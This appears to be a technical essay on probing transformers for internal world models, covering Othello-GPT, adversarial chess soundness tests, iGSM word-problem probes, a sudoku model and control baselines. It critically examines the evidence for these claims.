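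They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a start, a destination and then a list of directions, such as north or east. One model was trained on shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The table gives percentages. The probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the last layer.

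| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The shortest-paths model passes the next-turn test, and its probe finds the right intersection nine times out of ten, but the model usually fails both new tests. These failures mattered in practice when Vafa and colleagues added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

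When half of its turns were replaced, 97% of the routes produced by the model trained on random walks were still valid, despite its compression score of 50%. That score also depends heavily on the probability cut-off above which a token counts as allowed. It was 16% at a cut-off of 10% and 99% at one in a million, although recall on the distinction test fell to 11% at the lower cut-off. The model did not pass both tests at any cut-off, but a low compression score is weaker evidence of failure than the collapse of the shortest-paths model under detours.

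Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the Othello-GPT models. The model trained on random games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction recall, and it kept almost all its games legal under detours. The championship model scored 0% and 27%, possibly because its training games contain few bad moves and it gives legal but foolish moves a probability below the 1% cut-off. But it also did badly under detours, which don't depend on a cut-off. With 1% of moves replaced at random, only 66% of its games stayed legal. If a game lasts 60 moves, 55% of games have no replaced move, so only about a quarter of the others can have stayed legal.

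*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which discusses this work for economists, notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions, as they did for the random-walk model.

### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cut-off by looking only at the move the model chooses. They call a model sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal sequence that has at least one legal continuation. Soundness doesn't require the model to identify all the legal moves, and a single counterexample disproves it.

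Twenty-four chess models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, were trained, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets held random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned to predict either the next token or all the legal moves. For each objective, some models had ordinary training and others were trained together with a probe for the board.

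In the test, the model played Black and always chose its most probable move. One of five programs chose White's moves, which were always legal. Each model played 1,000 games against each program, starting from short openings taken from its own training data. The table gives the results for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, as percentages of games. A game counts as a failure if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

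| How White chooses a legal move | All failures | Illegal move | False end of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| The move the model finds most probable | 17.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| The move the model finds least probable | 51.6 | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2 | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| The move that makes the probe's error largest | 54.1 | 13.4 | 38.2 |

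This model chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary games, but it failed in nearly every game against the illegal-move adversary. About half of these failures were false endings, according to a breakdown in an appendix. The breakdown's two columns don't add up to the totals. For random play, they account for only 25.7 of the 67.3 points, so most of those failures remain unexplained.

None of the 24 models was sound. More training data helped in every case, and the next-token models trained on large sets of good games seemed the most robust. The illegal-move adversary beat the Lichess model in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, 30 by each player, the adversary won 86.4%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a model looks sound because it steers the game towards familiar positions.

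Many models, especially those trained on large datasets to predict every legal move, also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The researchers conclude that these models don't represent the board abstractly, independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 normally learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach. A model that tracked the board perfectly could therefore still fail there. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama, a later design that uses rotary embeddings. Those models were less sound overall and still biased towards 150 moves, but some could choose legal moves beyond that point. A failure on longer inputs may therefore come from how a network encodes position, not from the method it has learned for the task.

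### Does the chess model use the board that the probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted a linear probe to each model's last layer to predict the content of all 64 squares. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the probe predicted 95.5% of squares correctly. Empty squares raise this figure because they are easy to predict. Accuracy was 88.1% on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one.

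They conclude that in most of the models the board found by the probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. They give four main reasons:

- The adversary that maximises the probe's error is weak. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, positions that confuse the probe should also confuse the model.
- Training the model and the probe together hardly improved soundness. With 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose to 100%, but the illegal-move adversary still beat the model in 97.6% of games.
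- The researchers computed how the last-layer activation would have to change to improve the probe's prediction, and how it would have to change to improve the model's. The two directions were almost at right angles.
- Under the probe-guided attack, most of the illegal moves were illegal on the probed board too. Only 14.4% of them would have been legal there, so a misread board explains few of the errors.

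The evidence for the first point depends on what counts as a failure. The probe-guided adversary caused fewer total failures than random play against all twelve models trained on random games, but more illegal moves against eleven of them. Random play also gave the next-token model more chances to fail, because its games lasted an average of 106 moves after the opening, compared with 44 for the probe-guided adversary. Per move, the probe-guided adversary caused failures about twice as often.

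Even a weak result for this adversary would be hard to interpret. The probe's error is summed over the whole board, and a mistake about a distant pawn needn't affect whether the next move is legal. The probe may also fail on an unusual position that the model represents correctly.

The right angles are weak evidence about earlier layers, because the probe reads the last layer, after which only the output step remains. If the model used the board in layer 6 to work out which moves are legal, it could still hold the board in one set of directions and the chosen move in another by layer 12, and the researchers would have found the same right angles.

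The last point also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the board. A model that correctly represents where every piece stands but fails to account for a check will also choose moves that are illegal on the probed board. The paper's error analysis fits this. Only two of its seven error types, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. The most common types included moving a piece that is blocked or must stay where it is because of a check, and mistakes such as jumping over other pieces.

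The experiment with joint training supports the narrower claim that an accurate probe is no evidence that the model follows the rules, because a probe can read the whole board from a model that an adversary can still force into an error in almost every game. The experiment leaves open whether the model uses the board, since Balogh and Jelasity changed only the moves in the game, not the model's representation of the board.

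### The standard to state before interpreting a probe

A probing study should state what counts as a correct output, which inputs it tested, how often the model was correct on them, and how well a model could score without doing the task. For iGSM-med, the study could report that the model gets every solution step right on at least 99% of new problems with up to 15 operations from the same generator. It should also report accuracy on the longest of these problems separately, and the score for always giving the most common answer.

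Soundness is too strict as a general requirement, since none of the 24 chess models meets it. A researcher explaining how a model usually chooses its move can accept rare errors, if the explanation is limited to the kinds of game tested. The claim that a model has learned the rules needs stronger evidence, from tests on inputs that are unlikely under the training data, such as detours or random openings. The championship version of Othello-GPT would meet a standard of 90% legal moves on ordinary games, but it would fail a test on such inputs.

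The researcher should also report the probe's accuracy separately for problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong. If the probe for the partial sum is equally accurate on both, either the errors arise after that sum or the model doesn't use it. If the probe fails mainly where the model fails, the errors are more likely to come from the sum, though hard problems could also cause both failures independently.

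## Decoding studies of board games and word problems

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games chooses a legal move 99.99% of the time, and the iGSM model solves about 99% of new problems of familiar length. Both models have therefore learned a working method that probes could help find. Researchers have probed both in detail. They read Othello-GPT's activations on its usual input, but added words to the iGSM model's input before probing it.

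### Probing Othello-GPT for colours

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, after each move, whether each square was empty, black or white. They fitted both linear probes and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer to the output of each of the model's eight layers, and repeated this with an untrained network. An average position has about 30 empty squares out of 64, so always guessing "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong after each layer.

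| Layer | Untrained, linear | Championship games, linear | Random games, linear | Untrained, nonlinear | Championship games, nonlinear | Random games, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
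| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes always got at least 20% of squares wrong, which is not much better than they did on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes, which have an extra hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at layer 7 of the random-games model, but on the untrained network they did almost no better than the linear probes.

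Much of the linear probes' accuracy probably came from identifying whether a square was occupied, which is easy to tell from the move list. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed its colour at random would be wrong on 26.5% of squares, half of the 53% that were occupied. The linear probe after the first layer of the untrained network had almost exactly this error rate. If the probes on the random-games model also identified every occupied square, the best linear probe got the colour wrong on about 38% of those squares, and the best nonlinear probe on about 3%.

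Li and colleagues split individual positions at random into training and test data, so two positions one move apart in the same game could end up in different sets. This might have inflated the nonlinear probe's test accuracy. But the probe on the untrained network had the same advantage and was still wrong on 25% of squares, so the split cannot explain much of the difference in accuracy between probes on the trained and untrained networks.

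They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on the labels. They used the same random-games model and board positions but labelled the squares by player instead of colour. On odd-numbered turns, black squares counted as "mine" and white squares as "yours", and on even-numbered turns the reverse. They tested the new probes on 1,000 separate games. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, converted from the paper's accuracies, and keeps the paper's layer numbering.

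| Labels and probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, linear | 37.8 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Colours, nonlinear | 36.6 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Mine/yours, linear | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last row probably starts after the first layer, and the other two at the embedding. Before the first attention layer, the probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so no probe there could sort squares into three classes with 90.9% accuracy. With the last row moved one column to the right, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still does better than the nonlinear probe for colours at every layer.

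The reason is the same one that kept a linear probe from detecting whether the adder's sum was odd. Suppose one direction in the activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns. A square is black when the two numbers have the same sign and white when they differ, so colour is the product of the two numbers, which no weighted sum can express. A nonlinear probe can learn this product, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded with either set of labels. A linear colour probe fitted only to odd turns would also have worked, because black always means "mine" on those turns.

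It makes sense for training to produce this representation, because the rule that a move must trap the opponent's discs is the same on every turn when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The model would need two versions of the rule if it used black and white. Some attention heads look back only at the current player's moves and others only at the opponent's, which fits this explanation. Each of these heads therefore switches between odd and even positions in the move list from one turn to the next.

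Some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself rather than the model. As a baseline, Nanda and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to an untrained network and report an accuracy of only 34% to 37%. This baseline is too low to be useful, since always guessing "empty" does better. A more demanding comparison would be a rule that assigns each square to whoever played there. The rule would often be right, because a disc belongs to its first owner unless it has changed colour an odd number of times, and a linear probe could apply it to a model that only stored the moves. Neither table includes this rule. But attention can copy the list of moves in the first layer, and the probe's error then falls from 9.1% to 0.4% over the next six layers, so something in those layers must be tracking the flips.

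Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Few squares flip on any turn, so they measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It rose from 75% in the first layer reported to 97% in the sixth. The flipped discs are the difference between the old board and the new one, which would be useful to a model that updated the board one move at a time. The result was unexpected because an eight-layer transformer can't update the board that way over a 60-move game, at least not with one layer per move. The model must compute the board in some other way, which the probe doesn't reveal.

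### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the model worked out the board and then used it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues looked in each position for the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. They read the predictions at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations.

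In the first half of a game, the board appeared at an earlier layer than the legal moves or at the same layer. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The test required all 64 squares to be right, which is strict because a move's legality depends on only some of them, but looser versions gave similar results.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game the model can use simpler rules. With few empty squares left, most of them are legal moves, so the model may only need to know which squares are empty and what surrounds them. They think the model probably runs several methods in parallel rather than ceasing to use its board representation, because changing that representation still changed its moves in these positions. A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, averaged over whole games, would not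 reveal this.

### Seven models compared without probes

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, doubt that probes are the right tool. They object that a probe can pick up spurious correlations, finds only the properties someone looks for, and doesn't show how the information fits together. They therefore trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games and compared the models' activations with one another.

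On the full set of random games, all seven models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary text. When they had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. On championship games, the rate was 3.3% to 13.7% for one move and 22% to 37% for two.

Yuan and Søgaard ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to the other's. In one version, they fitted the map using paired vectors from 1,000 games. In the other, they used no pairs. Instead, they trained a second network to identify which model a vector came from, and trained the map to prevent it from doing so. They report similarities of up to 99% and call this considerably stronger evidence than probing that the models learn the layout of the board.

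The match between the models' final vectors is strong evidence that the models resemble each other, but weaker evidence that they represent the board. In random games, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves, and models with an error below 0.1% must all come close to this. The models compute that prediction directly from their final vectors, so these vectors will contain much the same information about legal moves, and a linear map may align them whether or not the models represent the board. The researchers also found that the models place the squares in a sensible spatial arrangement, but this may only be because neighbouring squares become playable at similar times. The "mine" and "yours" probes give more specific evidence, because they predict what is on each square, and each prediction could have been wrong.

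### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

In an informal 2026 experiment, a probe also did worse because its labels didn't match the model's. A researcher trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a sudoku-solving program, including its wrong guesses and backtracking. The model solved 97.5% of new grids. The researcher then fitted linear probes at the point where the model had read the starting digits but not yet placed any of its own.

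Probes for the digit in each cell of the sudoku grid had an average AUC of 0.983, where AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. This is high, but one might expect a perfect score because the starting digits are in the model's input. Probes for whether a given digit appeared anywhere in a given row, column or box had an AUC of 1.0. The model seems to organise the grid by these units, which are the ones that the rules of sudoku refer to.

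The size of the model's residual stream may be part of the reason. With 576 dimensions, it has room for an independent direction for each of the 27 × 9 = 243 combinations of digit and row, column or box, but not for each of the 81 × 9 = 729 combinations of cell and digit.

Other probes identified which digits were still possible in each empty cell, also with perfect scores. This follows from the same representation, because a digit is possible in a cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. A linear probe only has to add three numbers, each 0 or 1, and check whether the total is 0.

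The perfect scores alone don't show that the model learned much. Whether a 7 appears in the top row is a sum over nine possible input tokens, so a linear probe might find it in a network that had only added up its input. An untrained network would be a useful comparison. The difference in scores between the two sets of labels is more informative, because a researcher who probed only the cells would naturally have concluded that the model represents the grid imperfectly.

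### Six properties of a word problem

Othello always has the same 64 squares, so each square can have its own probe. An iGSM problem mentions a few of about 100,000 possible quantities, and most of them never appear in the same problem twice. Ye and colleagues therefore needed a probe that takes a quantity's name as input. They defined six target variables, in which A and B stand for any quantities in the problem.

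| Target variable | What it means | Where the text stops |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | A is necessary for the answer | After the problem and question |
| dep(A, B) | A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | After the problem |
| known(A) | The solution has already computed A | Before or between solution sentences |
| value(A) | The value of A from 0 to 22, or 23 if the solution has not computed it yet | Same |
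| can_next(A) | The solution has computed everything that A depends on, so A could come next | Same |
| nece_next(A) | can_next(A) and nece(A) are both true | Same |

The backpack problem shows how the last two differ. Once the solution has computed the 22 backpacks per film studio, it could next compute the number of film studios at Riverview High, which depends only on those 22 backpacks and the 17 daypacks per dance studio. So can_next is true for the Riverview film studios, but nece and nece_next are false because the question is about Central High.

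A model that writes only necessary steps must somehow distinguish the quantities for which `nece_next` is true from the others. The variables `known` and `value` are less interesting because a probe can get both from the solution text.

### A probe that adds to the input

Ye and colleagues call their method V-probing, short for "variable probing". To find nece(A), they cut off the text at the end of the question and add a start marker, the name of A and an end marker. They run the model on this text and apply a linear classifier to the final layer's activation at the end marker. For dep(A, B), they put both names between the markers.

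The model never saw these markers in training, so the probe also changes the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. If E is the original table, the new one is E + UV, where U has eight numbers for each token and V consists of eight vectors of length 768. Every token's vector can therefore change, but only by a combination of the same eight vectors, which is called a rank-8 change. Training the probe adjusts U, V and the classifier together and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The test problems have solution templates that do not occur in the probe's training data.

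To check how much the probe learns by itself, the researchers repeat the procedure with a randomly initialised transformer. If the trained model scores much higher, they attribute the signal to its pretrained weights. They also argue that a rank of 8 is too small, compared with 768 dimensions, for the added parameters to do most of the computation.

These are good reasons to think that the trained weights matter. But V-probing does more than read an activation. It puts the name of A after the text, and all twelve layers process the name with access to everything before it. The model might therefore compute whether A is necessary only after the name appears, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had done so beforehand. The change to the embedding also applies to the words of the problem, so it can alter how the model processes them.

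The fitting is also heavier than the small rank suggests. For the medium problems, it takes 100,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 25.6 million examples. An untrained network shows what this much fitting can achieve with random layers, but not what it can achieve by repurposing a trained network's existing skills.

Ye and colleagues left these experiments out of the 2025 conference version of their paper, though they say the full paper went through the conference's review.

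### How accurate the probes are

Ye and colleagues report high accuracy on all six variables compared with the untrained network and with always guessing the most common label, except on the hardest of the longer problems. Always answering "false" is right for 83% of dep labels and 92% of nece_next labels, so the table shows these two variables only for cases where the correct label is "true". The table covers medium problems with the question at the end, and all figures are percentages. The first row gives the share of solutions in which every step is correct when the model always picks its most probable token.

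| Operations in the solution | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct solutions | 99.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
| nece, all quantities | 99.8 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| nece_next, where true | 99.3 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| dep, where true | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

On the hard set, the share of correct solutions falls from 99.4% at 21 operations to 82.8% at 32. Probe accuracy falls from 99.6% to 95.5% for nece, and from 98.4% to 90.4% on cases where nece_next is true.

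The scores for nece and nece_next fall on the longer problems, along with the model's own performance, but those for dep hardly change. This may be because two quantities picked at random are often only a step or two apart, while a long problem contains necessary quantities many steps from the question. In a 20-layer model, Ye and colleagues found that the shallow layers were good at classifying quantities close to the question, and the deeper layers also handled more distant ones, up to eight steps away. They infer that the model works backwards from the question, layer by layer. The pattern is consistent with this, though distant quantities would probably be harder for any method.

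The probe's scores are per quantity, so they are higher than per-problem scores would be. Suppose a problem with 23 operations has 20 quantities, and the probe is wrong about each one 5.3% of the time. If the errors were independent, the probe would get all 20 right in only 34% of problems. Yet the model solves 77% of them, and its correct solutions contain almost no unnecessary steps. Perhaps the probe's errors are concentrated in the problems that the model fails, where they would have to affect about 23% of quantities. Otherwise, the model often solves problems for which the probe's list is wrong, so the list can't be a plan that the model has to follow. Scoring the probe separately on solved and failed problems would show which explanation is right.

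### Do the probe and the model make the same mistakes?

The best evidence from Ye and colleagues comes from individual mistakes. The model almost never writes out an unnecessary quantity on ordinary problems, so they took finished problems and replaced the question. In the correct solutions that still contained unnecessary quantities, they checked how the probe for nece (whether a quantity is necessary for the answer) had classified those quantities at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

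In problems with 15 operations and the question at the end, the model wrote out 332 unnecessary quantities. The probe had correctly classified 105 of them (31.6%) as unnecessary and predicted that the other 227 would be necessary. Across all quantities in these problems, the probe was right 93.4% of the time. In longer medium problems, it correctly classified about 36% to 49% of the unnecessary quantities that the model wrote out, and in hard problems about 17% to 24%.

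This is stronger evidence than a high average, which a probe could also reach by computing the correct label itself from information about the problem text. In that case, the probe's errors shouldn't depend on the model's, and with an error rate of 6.6% it should get about 22 of the 332 wrong. Unnecessary quantities may be harder than necessary ones, but even if they were half of all quantities and accounted for every error, the expected number would be about 44, and the actual number is 227. The probe's output therefore follows what the model goes on to do, even where that differs from the correct answer.

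Still, the probe and the model could fail together without the probe detecting the model's plan. The probe learned from ordinary iGSM problems, where some clue, such as how often the text mentions a quantity, may usually indicate whether the quantity is necessary. If the model and the probe both learned to rely on that clue, both would go wrong when a new question makes it misleading. One could test this by applying a simple counting rule, or a probe on an untrained network, to the same 332 quantities. If these made the same mistakes, the match between the probe and the model would be little evidence about the model's reasoning.

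The match also works much better in one direction than in the other. The 332 unnecessary quantities come from about 3,700 correct solutions. Even if each problem had only ten quantities, an error rate of 6.6% would give roughly 2,400 wrong labels in those solutions, and only 227 of them match an unnecessary step. So when the model writes something unnecessary, the probe has usually made the same mistake, but most of the probe's mistakes have no counterpart in what the model writes. (This assumes that the errors are not heavily concentrated in the problems that the model fails.)

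The probe's errors match the model's unnecessary steps more closely when the question comes before the problem. In that setting, the probe labeled 98.5% of all quantities correctly, but only 81 of the 373 that the model wrote out unnecessarily. By the same estimate, the probe got about 560 labels wrong, and 292 of those were for quantities the model wrote out unnecessarily.

Ye and colleagues did a similar analysis of wrong solutions. When the question came at the end, the model got about 8% of the 4,096 problems with 20 operations wrong, and in roughly two thirds of those its first mistake was to compute a quantity that wasn't ready. They looked at how the can_next and nece_next probes had classified these quantities and concluded that the model's errors come mainly from wrongly treating a quantity as ready.

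The numbers only partly support this. In medium problems, the can_next probe correctly classified 70% to 76% of these quantities as not ready. This is far below its usual 99%, so the probe's errors are connected to the model's mistakes, but in most cases the model made the mistake even though the probe was right. The nece_next probe was right in 42% to 52% of cases. Davis calls the claim to have explained the model's mistakes "very much overstated", and he has a point about can_next.

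The two probes' predictions also conflict. If nece_next is true, can_next must also be true. Yet for problems with 20 operations, the nece_next probe wrongly predicted "true" for 48% of these quantities, while the can_next probe did so for only 24%. So in at least 23% of cases, one prediction implied that the quantity was ready and the other implied that it was not.

Perhaps the nece_next probe partly detects which quantity the model is about to write. At the end of a sentence, the model has to predict the start of the next one, which names a quantity, normally one for which nece_next is true. A probe that detected the upcoming name would be right exactly when the model is, without revealing how the model chose the quantity. This doesn't explain the nece result as easily, because that probe classifies quantities that the model may not write until many sentences later.

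### Does the model learn dependencies it doesn't need?

Ye and colleagues base their most ambitious claim on quantities that are not needed for the answer, which solutions in the training data never compute. When A was unnecessary and the question came last, the probe for dep(A, B) was right at least 99% of the time on medium problems, whether the correct label was "true" or "false". The probe for can_next was right at least 98% of the time for such quantities. The researchers conclude that the model works out which quantities depend on which before it reads the question. They believe this is the first evidence of a language model learning skills beyond those needed to fit its training data, and suggest that it may hint at where the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence) could come from.

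Davis replies that they have misunderstood the training task. He argues that the model learns to predict the next token, not to solve the problem, and that the dependencies are probably relevant to that prediction. He says he has not examined the probing method and is not an expert in it, so his objection is about what the result means.

When a word problem ends with its question, the model can't tell while reading the problem which quantity it will be asked for. Working out the dependencies between quantities in advance leaves less to do in the few layers between the end of the question and the first word of the solution, although some of this work turns out to be useless for a given problem.

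The probe still detects the dependencies of unnecessary quantities when the question comes before the problem. Where A is unnecessary and does depend on B, accuracy on medium problems is between 97.8% and 98.8%, slightly lower than with the question at the end. On hard problems, it stays at about 99%. This format is the better test because, if the model computed dependencies only because a later question might need them, it could now ignore everything irrelevant, and the probe should do much worse on unnecessary quantities.

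Davis's reply can still explain this. The model also learns to predict the sentences of the problem, and the dependencies help with that even when the question comes first. The dependency graph has no loops, so if B already depends on A, the sentence that defines A can't mention B. A model that tracks dependencies can rule out some names and lower its loss. When the question comes last, the dependencies also help predict the question, which is never about a quantity that another necessary quantity depends on. Neither Davis nor Ye and colleagues measured how much this lowers the loss. One test would be to train a model on the same problems but count only the solution in the loss. If the probe still found the unnecessary dependencies with the question first, the model couldn't have learned them to predict the problem text.

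But the way V-probing works may be enough to explain the result. B is necessary for a question about A exactly when A depends on B, so when the researchers add the names of A and B to a problem, the model has to do what it does for every real question, which is to trace a quantity back to the things it depends on. A problem with 20 quantities has 380 ordered pairs, but V-probing tests them one at a time, so the model could trace the dependency after reading the names, without having stored the dependencies of all pairs. In that case, it would be applying the skill it learned in training to a different quantity. This would also fit the slightly lower scores on medium problems with the question first, because that model has never had to deal with a new name at the end of a problem.

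Davis also objects to the claim that the model plans ahead. He thinks the short solutions already imply this, since a system could not reliably write only necessary steps unless it had worked out the entire solution before starting. That goes too far, because the model could also choose the necessary quantities one at a time as it writes. Unlike the short solutions, the probe shows that the trained model can classify nearly all the quantities correctly before it has written any of the solution, at least when their names are added to the text. It doesn't show that the model does this when the names aren't added.

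A simpler problem generator could test this directly. If every problem used the same 20 quantities, each pair could have its own ordinary linear probe at the end of the problem, as each square does in Othello. No names would need to be added, so a high score would mean that the dependencies were already encoded at that point.

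## Control experiments that separate the model from the probe

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the model and partly on what the probe itself can compute from the input. Researchers use several controls to separate these contributions, and each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

### The input already contains the label

The mutual information I(y; h) measures how much an activation h reveals about a label y, whichever probe reads it. It equals H(y) − H(y | h), the uncertainty about y before and after seeing h. H is the entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p, in bits. A language model computes h from its input x and nothing else, so

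I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x).

No layer can add information about the label that the input lacked. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations h contain as much information about the label as the input x does if different inputs always produce different activations, because one could then recover x from h. They call this assumption mild, since two vectors of real numbers almost never coincide exactly.

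When the input determines the label, as in most synthetic tasks, finding information about the label in the activations doesn't show that the model computed it. In the adder, the first two addends together carry 13.3 bits, and their sum carries 7.4. Once the first attention layer of an untrained network has mixed the addends at the token 37, each of the 10,000 pairs almost certainly has its own vector there. The activation then holds all 7.4 bits about the sum, so training cannot add any. If a model added the numbers and kept only the result, the activation would hold less information in total, because 61 could also come from 25 and 36.

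A probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information I(y; h). If its average loss on new examples is L bits, the activation holds at least H(y) − L bits of information about the label. A better probe raises this bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available rather than the simple ones researchers usually prefer. They accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model.

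Real probes are far from perfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows. They compared multilingual BERT, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, but the estimated amount was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. The probes had limited data, and fastText's vectors were apparently easier for them to use. A probe's score therefore measures how easily that probe can learn to read the label from a given number of examples. This can change from layer to layer even if the information doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should study this "ease of extraction", which they leave undefined.

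### Exclusive-or with and without a network

Let a and b be random bits, and let the label y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one bit does not help predict y, but the two together determine it. Suppose a model has only copied the bits, so its representation h is (a, b).

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and answers 1 if the score is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which can't be positive and negative at once. The probe can get at most three cases right, for example by answering 1 whenever a + b is above ½, which fails only on (1, 1). The usual fitting procedure does worse if all four cases are equally common, because it sets the weights to zero and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

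A nonlinear probe can compute y with only one hidden unit, because y equals a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) in every case. The probe therefore scores 100% even on a model that has computed nothing. This seems like a good reason to use only linear probes.

However, a linear probe may be able to compute the exclusive-or of bits a and b if an untrained layer sits between them and the probe. For example, one of the layer's random units might be u = ReLU(0.8a + 0.7b − 0.9), which is 0.6 for (1, 1) and 0 otherwise. If the layer also passes on a and b, as a residual stream does, then the exclusive-or is the weighted sum a + b − (2/0.6)u. A linear probe can learn this sum and score 100%, even though the layer's random weights combined the bits only by accident.

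A linear probe can fit any labels for N different inputs if their activations are linearly independent, and a wide enough random layer will usually make them so. Arithmetic modulo 23 is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seemed. A linear probe can't find the sum modulo 23 from separate copies of two numbers, but there are only 529 pairs of numbers, and the iGSM model's residual stream has 768 dimensions. A linear probe on an untrained network of that size could in principle fit all 529 answers, though the rest of the problem's text also changes the activations, which would make this harder. A score near 100% would still show that the network had combined the numbers, but not that it had learned to do so during training.

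### Three baselines

Always guessing the most common label shows how much of a score comes from label imbalance. This baseline matters for iGSM, where one answer can be right 92% of the time. It is only 50% for exclusive-or, and it doesn't measure what the probe can compute.

Fitting the same probe to the raw input shows how well the probe does without the model. The adder's input could be two lists of 100 entries, each with a single 1 marking the addend. A linear probe can use the scoring rule given earlier to find every partial sum from these lists, so a score of 97% on the model's activations would not be evidence that the model had added anything.

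The random-weights baseline could miss this problem. An untrained network's layers scramble the addends, so a linear probe might score only 40% there. The trained model's 97% would then suggest that it had learned to add, when training might only have kept the addends in a readable form. With exclusive-or, the raw input is the weaker baseline, since a linear probe gets at most 75% from the bits and may get 100% from an untrained network. A study needs both baselines, and the trained model should beat the higher-scoring one. The published comparisons for Othello-GPT and the iGSM model include only the untrained networks, which scored far lower than the trained ones.

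### Properties that the task doesn't need

A model can beat all these baselines on a property that is useless for its task. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with tense, one encoder had no use for tense, while a matching encoder was trained on ordinary data, in which tense could matter. The probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the ordinary encoder, although comparing that encoder only with guessing would suggest that it had learned a lot about tense.

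Much of that signal came from pretrained word vectors, which models trained from random weights on synthetic data don't have. Such models can still encode properties that are useless for their task, like the irrelevant letter in the same researchers' string-comparison task.

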